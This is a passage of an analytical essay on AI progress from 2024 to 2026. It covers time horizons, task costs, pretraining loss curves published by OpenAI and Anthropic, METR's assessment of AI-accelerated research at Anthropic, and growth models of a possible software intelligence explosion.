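In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure to extrapolate from, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks can have a large effect. Suppose again that the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, and that the model fails some share of tasks regardless of length, perhaps because the request was unclear or a file was missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model has to succeed on well over 80% of the rest.

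| Impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest | 80% horizon, as a share of its length with no impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 1/2 |
| 15% | 94% | 1/4 |
| 19% | 99% | 1/20 |
| 20% | 100% | No horizon at any length |

If nearly a fifth of the companies' tasks were impossible, that could explain much of the gap without any difference in skill. But "impossible" can include unclear requests. A good engineer asks what an unclear request means, and an agent that guesses wrong has failed at part of the job. OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real work. So Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon on tests doesn't mean anyone can safely hand over 27 hours of real work.

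He also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain that, since it would shorten the horizon by the same factor in both months. Gains on tests may be carrying over less and less to real work, or researchers may have given the agents harder jobs as they improved. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. The period is also short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should have grown only about 2.2-fold in four months, and the table shows how far a small change in the mix of tasks can move an 80% horizon. The evidence that the gap is large is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is growing.

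A similar problem is that code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. In METR's study of three open-source projects, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. In the NanoGPT runs, METR estimated that about 70% of the best models' contributions met the maintainer's standard. If 30% of a model's passing work is unacceptable whatever the task length, the model has to pass the tests on 71% of tasks to produce acceptable work half the time. With the same curve as before, that cuts its 50% horizon by 60%. The doubling time stays the same as long as the rejection rate does. If the rejection rate falls as models improve, usefulness grows faster than the test trend, or more slowly if the rate rises.

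### What a completed task costs

A rising score can also hide a rising bill. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* calculates that the price of input tokens fell about sixtyfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. It also finds that on most benchmarks of agentic and professional work, the cheapest current models matched the best models of three months earlier. But a user who wants a working program pays for every token the agent uses, including those it spends on failures:

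$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{success rate}}$$

Even if the price per token falls sixtyfold, an agent that uses a hundred times as many tokens costs more to run. Running all of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* cost about $285 with Hunyuan hy4, a cheap model, and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. That comes to $19 per solved task with hy4 and $838 with Astra. Astra solved roughly 21 more tasks, at a cost of about $1,400 for each additional one.

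These are list prices for models available at the same time, so they don't show whether the cost of a given task is rising or falling from year to year. Nor is $838 necessarily expensive, since it buys less than six hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contributors. Some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen, which suggests that the company values the results highly. But a comparison between model generations can separate greater skill from heavier spending only if it holds the budget fixed or gives scores at several budgets.

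## Whether progress slowed or sped up between 2024 and 2026

Tests of programming and mathematics mostly show AI progress speeding up between 2024 and 2026. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is strong. A second speed-up, from late 2025, is clearest at Anthropic, and people dispute its size and cause. They also disagree about how to interpret a sudden improvement in OpenAI's base models in 2026.

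### The speed-up of 2024

In April 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether progress had followed a straight line or a steepening curve (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). They compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each one to the scores of models released before a cut-off date, used it to predict scores over the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. Predicting later scores is a stricter test than fitting old ones, because a flexible curve can match old scores without predicting new ones well.

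They applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several maths tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for machine-learning tasks. On the first three, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up rather than following a straight line. Separate lines for reasoning models and all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

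Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the researchers also ran the test on daily values interpolated between record-setting models and reached the same conclusions. But several steepening curves predicted the scores almost as well as the two straight lines did, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once and then stayed steady, as the two lines imply, or was still speeding up, as an exponential curve would imply.

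Epoch AI suspects that reasoning models caused the change. But within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute on each answer, so the scores can't separate the effects of these three changes. The timing also doesn't match perfectly, because some fits to METR's data put the start of the faster trend in early 2024, months before OpenAI released a preview of o1.

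WeirdML, a programming test, showed no acceleration. It gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that progress sped up equally across all kinds of programming. The other three measures mostly cover the kinds of programming and mathematics that developers have worked hardest to improve.

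METR's time horizons suggest that the faster pace lasted but didn't increase much further. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same as after METR's November update.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The best evidence for a second speed-up comes from an outside assessment of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

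The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR's central estimate is that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's chart shows AECI rising by about 29 points a year after the change. The earlier pace would then be about 15 points a year.

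The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data and method. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and a fall to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for the team's broader conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

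Using unreleased models also makes a difference because, Mowshowitz explains, with public models alone one could argue that scores had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and had otherwise risen at the same pace. If the old pace of 15 points a year had continued, with a single jump of 14 points, the gain over that year would be 29 points, the same as if the pace had nearly doubled. The next year's gain, however, would drop back to 15.

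Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that simple version. dprkay tried a compromise and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. This fit assumes that one unnamed model in METR's chart belongs to the Mythos family. If the fit is right, part of the apparent acceleration came from moving to a larger kind of model, which a developer can't do every year.

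Newer scores don't settle whether progress slowed or sped up. Anthropic's best internal model scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, a rate of about 27 points a year, which is close to METR's trend. But its internal model from August scored 175.8, and measuring from August to November gives 42 points a year. Over a few months, one unusually strong or weak model can greatly change the apparent pace.

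METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

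Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessment team found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include the team's reasons for considering AI the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

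A few months earlier, in August, Anthropic had been more cautious in a public report, writing that AI was speeding up its research significantly but less than twofold. In an unpublished version of that report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR used figures from the unpublished version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

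The result surprised some experts. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose argument about training environments appears earlier, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### One speed-up at each company

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, in which AI research assistants play little part. The writer argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, when they began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

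The invented example below shows how this could look to someone outside the labs. Lab A improves by 8 points a year until year 1, then by 16 points a year. Lab B improves by 10 points a year until year 2, then by 20 points a year.

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | – |
| 1 | 118 | 120 | 120 | 10 |
| 2 | 134 | 130 | 134 | 14 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 16 |
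| 4 | 166 | 170 | 170 | 20 |

The best score seems to accelerate every year, although each lab changed pace only once. It ends up rising only twice as fast as at the start, whereas someone who saw two separate speed-ups and multiplied them would expect it to rise four times as fast. nostalgebraist makes the same point about the real data, and adds that nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to help much with research.

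Revenue figures show a similar effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company grew faster than before. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, total growth is about 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half.

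METR's lower figure for all developers together fits nostalgebraist's reading. OpenAI's earlier speed-up had already raised the industry's pace, so Anthropic's later one would add less to it. If reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups, the one-time-gain argument from the section on reinforcement learning compute would also apply to Anthropic, but later than to OpenAI.

Two facts count against this explanation. Anthropic was already making large gains without better pretraining by February 2025, well before its pace changed in late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 on AECI, up from 132.9 for the previous version four months earlier, with the same pretraining loss. Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026, which a later start to reinforcement learning can't explain, because reinforcement learning happens after pretraining. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement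 learning and still judged AI assistance to be the main cause. Reinforcement learning could still have caused a good part of the change.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge base models mostly from finished products. On 22 November, OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from its own codebase. The usual definition of this loss, also called log-perplexity, is

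$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in late 2026, has a loss of 0.761. If OpenAI follows the usual definition, the typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40% to 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old pace, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years. They left out an unreleased model from November, whose loss was even lower, at 0.732.

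The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report by a Swedish technology site, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted. Even four times faster is a large change, and it is surprising if a developer only adds compute, since standard scaling laws predict that each added unit of compute lowers loss by less than the one before.

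In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that most of the change has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had a well-known failure to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed this, gw argues, it could apply the research that had been delayed and then use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

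The dates are compatible with this explanation. Spud appeared near the bend in METR's chart, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later by gw's estimate. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves time for at least one further increase in scale. gw doesn't claim to have proved the explanation, but thinks it should be the default until someone offers a better one, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

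*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a chart that shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and renewed improvement starting at GPT-5.3. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra averages about 0.057 a year over the two and a half years between them. Steady work at that rate, with most of the results arriving in 2026, would produce the same endpoints as a sudden acceleration. That rate is still faster than the long-run average of 0.022 a year, but the long-run average includes the years when pretraining had stalled.

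If the catch-up explanation is right, the steep fall in loss will end once OpenAI has used up the delayed work. The November model hadn't reached that point, since its loss was another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. Even if so, AI may also have sped up progress by helping OpenAI solve its problems or find new improvements.

The change in trend may partly reflect how loss was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 1,000 tokens is 900, or 0.9 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 longer tokens, the loss becomes 1.0 per token even if the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change could have made the trend before 2024 look flatter than it was, but it would not explain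 a fall in loss in 2026 among models that share a tokenizer.

OpenAI acknowledges that the set of unseen code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Loss also depends on training choices that may not matter to the finished model, such as how quickly the developer reduces the learning rate at the end of pretraining. A change in such a choice in early 2026 would add to the fall in loss. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the test code, which later models could then predict more easily than human-written code.

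### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its own record on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a response to OpenAI's decision to share. The table gives selected figures for both companies as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only within the same company.

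| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
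| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. From April to the internal model of November, it fell at about 0.043 a year, a little over twice as fast. The comparison favours the later period because the unreleased model is dated from when it first existed, while the others are dated from their release. Among released models, loss has fallen only from 0.250 to 0.237 since April.

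In an update to its earlier analysis, METR similarly found that Anthropic's loss seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, Techkoll reports. METR attributed part of the difference to OpenAI's relatively flat loss before 2026, a period in which Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account of OpenAI, since a company with less delayed work should show a smaller sudden improvement. But a backlog specific to OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic also improved somewhat faster.

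### GPT-4o and o3

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI, although the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built both on the same base model, so almost all of the difference must come from post-training and from how much each model computes when it answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

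GPT-4.5 is the opposite case, with a better base model than o3 but a score 12 points lower. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. Later training can take a model well above that minimum.

Some of Anthropic's recent models show the same thing. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, released about two months earlier, although its pretraining loss was only 0.002 lower. METR's post-2025 trend would predict a gain of about 4.8 points in two months. So even in mid-2026, with models that were already very strong, Anthropic kept up its fast pace over one release with barely any improvement in pretraining loss. The figures don't show how much more training this took.

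When OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, METR's own combined measure, sped up to match. OpenAI's models gained 22 AECI points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3 (about 24 a year), while loss hardly changed. They gained 27 points in the 19 months between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra (about 17 a year), while loss fell by 0.141. The first period includes the one-off jump to reasoning models, so the lower rate in the second doesn't prove a slowdown, but AECI gains certainly didn't speed up sevenfold.

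On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation. They suggested that a model's score depends on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses extra output tokens, and that the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. For example, one model might find a bug immediately because its base model knows the library well. Another might write ten times as much text, try several wrong ideas, run the tests and find the same bug. The ECI and METR's index let models vary how many output tokens they use, so both models could earn the same score.

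On this account, OpenAI made progress mainly through better use of long reasoning until 2025, and then increasingly through better base models. The capability trend could have stayed smooth even as the main source of progress changed. METR offers this as a hypothesis in a research note, and Techkoll points out that METR reviews these notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

The hypothesis bears directly on diminishing returns. If reinforcement learning on a fixed base model had kept its early pace, adding much better base models should have made capability rise faster. It didn't, possibly because the returns to post-training had fallen and better pretraining made up for the loss. But the ECI may also measure very strong models poorly, or OpenAI could have given its newest base models less reinforcement learning so far than the older ones. The public figures aren't enough to distinguish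 between these explanations.

### The record in mathematics

Models were also already strong at mathematics, another skill in which developers can often check answers automatically. Progress on Epoch AI's maths index, which combines competition problems with the much harder FrontierMath, sped up along with progress on the ECI. But these tests use problems with known answers, whereas open problems show whether models can go beyond what people have already solved.

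In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times that record.

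Among the top 300 problems, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples (single examples that disprove a conjecture), compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. The wave therefore did not consist mainly of counterexamples, which might take more search than insight to find.

This is strong evidence that gains in a checkable skill hadn't stopped at the level of expert humans. It is weaker evidence about how quickly ability grew, because a count of solved problems can jump even when ability rises smoothly. Suppose 30 of the 100 problems are about equally difficult. A slight improvement could then take a model from solving none of them to solving all 30. Also, at the recent pace, solvers would finish the 68 remaining problems in about 13 months, and the number of new solutions would then fall to zero however capable the models had become.

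Programming may not follow the same path as mathematics. A mathematician can use large amounts of compute on one famous problem and needs only one correct proof, whereas a programmer wants an agent that does thousands of ordinary jobs reliably and cheaply. A proof can also be checked against a fixed statement, but many software projects have no fixed specification. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence about the most difficult well-specified programming problems, such as finding a faster algorithm, than about everyday software work.

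### How much of the progress came from synthetic data

The speed-up of 2024 is the part of this period's progress most plausibly due to synthetic data. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from synthetic data. But 22 points is closer to an upper limit on synthetic data's contribution than an estimate of it, because part of the gain came from letting o3 write much longer answers, and people created many of the problems, tests and methods used to train it.

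The later falls in pretraining loss are much harder to attribute. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data contributed more than better model designs to pretraining progress up to 2025, but they did not test synthetic data. Patel and Han note that developers clearly use synthetic data widely. They warn that if its benefits are limited, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from material of mixed quality.

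Larger final training runs explain less of the progress than many people had assumed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in training. Kaplan attributes much of the progress to better algorithms, according to 机器之心, but adds that developers still need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model with a modest training run can therefore still depend on a great deal of earlier computing to produce its data.

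METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration covers all the ways AI helps the company's researchers, including writing code and running experiments, so it isn't an estimate for synthetic data either. If a coding agent helps an engineer fix a bug in the pretraining software, the next model improves even if its training data contains nothing that a model wrote.

To measure the contribution of synthetic data, a developer would have to train two otherwise similar frontier models, one with it and one without. The public loss curves and capability scores compare models that differ in data, compute, design and training methods. They show that progress continued in skills where models were already strong, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows that training on a model's own checked attempts can account for a large gain. But they don't show how much synthetic data contributed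 to changes in performance after o3.

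## When AI also improves the training methods

When a model stops improving in a training loop, developers can sometimes restart its progress by changing the method, for example by computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision. Researchers find such changes by writing code, running experiments and studying the results, and AI now does a growing share of that work. If models that program well help find new training methods, those methods could make up for the diminishing returns within each training loop.

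### One flattening curve after another

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind *Tülu 3*, sees the recent history of language models as a series of S-shaped curves. He attributes one rise to much larger models, with GPT-4 in 2023, and another, by 2025, to reasoning models. He expects AI-assisted development to bring a third, but warns that every such curve feels exponential at the start.

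A model can keep improving steadily, even though the gains from each training method level off, if new methods keep arriving and add as much as earlier ones. Suppose a new method arrives every year and each eventually adds 10 points to the model's score. The score then rises by about 10 points a year. But if the first method adds 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all of them together can never add more than 20 points.

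The methods may also get harder to find. If each one takes 20% more research than the last, the tenth takes about five times as much work as the first, and a team of constant size finds them ever more slowly. To keep finding one method a year, the team has to do 20% more research each year. Developers have so far achieved this kind of growth by hiring people and buying chips. The question is whether better AI can provide that growth instead.

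### A growth model with two outcomes

Economists have a standard formula for this. Let $S$ be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and let $E$ be research effort. Then the growth rate of $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,E^{a}S^{-b}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ measures how fast new ideas get harder to find.

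Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of $S$ lets those chips do twice as much research, so $E$ grows in proportion to $S$, and the growth rate is proportional to $S^{a-b}$. Progress speeds up if $a/b$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows two cases with $a = 0.7$ where the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | $b = 1$ (ratio 0.7) | $b = 0.54$ (ratio 1.3) |
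|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 14.8 months | 10.7 months |
| 5th doubling | 28 months | 7.7 months |
| 10th doubling | 78 months | 4.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 30 years | 6.4 years |

Each doubling takes 23% longer than the last when $b = 1$, and about 10% less time when $b = 0.54$. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if research effort grows too slowly to make up for the diminishing returns.

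In the accelerating case, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within ten years, which is impossible, so the ratio must eventually fall. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that after AI automates research, software could become $10^6$ to $10^{16}$ times more efficient before reaching its limits. The ratio may also start out low. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes the research loop as an S-curve in which early models are too weak to help much, the process then sustains itself for a time, and later models find few improvements left.

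### What the published estimates show

Researchers estimate the ratio from historical growth in effort and efficiency. If both grow steadily, the formula implies that efficiency grows $a/b$ times as fast as effort. For example, if effort doubled 10 times while efficiency doubled 13 times, the ratio is 1.3. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used this approach to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares that paper's range of 1 to 4 with other published figures, including the following.

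| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of $a/b$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That estimate and the one for computer vision come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill. They warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

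Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe several weaknesses in these estimates. Compute grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so the estimates may attribute gains from more chips to researchers, which would make the ratio look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the software around the model, which would make it look too low. Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill count people who have published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields.

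Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results over three areas of AI research and get $a = 1.40$ and $b = 1.01$. An $a$ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, so growing compute may have distorted the estimate.

The ratio of $a$ to $b$ determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between them determines how quickly. With the averaged values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.54$, the ratio is nearly the same, but the tenfold rise takes more than three years.

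Tadepalli's analysis splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much of that work a chip can do. Improving efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed number of chips then has to cover more and more tasks.

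To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Under the central estimates, capability grows easily fast enough for progress to accelerate, while efficiency grows barely fast enough. Both grew fast enough in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the speed at which AI labour gets cheaper is the more likely bottleneck. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

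### How much AI contributes to research now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that eightfold "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that access to Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold compared with having no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

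Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so gains this large are unlikely in a real training run.

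In another experiment, AI agents worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A model judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

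Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting by November that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

Faster staff don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments and training runs need compute too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the formula

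$$\text{research speed} = L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is how many times faster employees work and $C$ is how many times more compute they have for experiments. If employees work four times as fast with the same compute, research speeds up about 2.15-fold. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up about 1.75-fold. The exponents are uncertain, and the range it considers plausible gives anything from 1.3 to 2.1. Redwood Research doubted that staff were really working four times as fast, and guessed about 1.55.

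Cotra does a similar calculation in reverse. If AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, as METR's assessment suggests, Cotra estimates that researchers must be working about ten times as fast. Redwood Research's formula gives a lower figure, roughly five times, partly because Cotra's estimate accounts for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff report. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's evidence for AI's role is mostly redacted, so the staff reports support the estimate less than they appear to.

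### When writing code is no longer the slow step

Better programming may also help research less and less. Suppose writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes that part $s$ times as fast. The whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. If coding takes half of a project's time, writing code twice as fast speeds up the project 1.33-fold, ten times as fast gives 1.82-fold, and even instant code can't give more than twofold. Anthropic ran into this limit when human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

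But programming skill is useful for more than writing code quickly. A model that understands software well can also review it. Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. A good programmer can also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If better code halves it, the team can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which may help more than writing the code faster.

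Choosing experiments well probably matters even more. According to a reader's reply to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027* assumes that AI speeds up research about fivefold once it fully automates research engineering, and about 25-fold once it outperforms people at all AI research. The reader thought threefold more realistic for the engineering stage. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how a training loop could keep improving a model's programming while adding less and less to the research loop, unless the training also improves the model's research judgement.

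### Tom Davidson's three stages

In November 2026, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought divided the research loop into three stages and asked what METR's assessment of Anthropic revealed about each. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes them as follows:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, if compute doesn't hold it back.
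3. More effort produces more capable models.

He now considers the first stage much stronger than he used to, because the supply of AI labour at Anthropic seemed to have grown very fast while models improved by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He changed his mind only slightly about the second. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute, but doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. The third stage looked a bit stronger because, according to METR, factors other than AI also helped speed up progress in late 2025.

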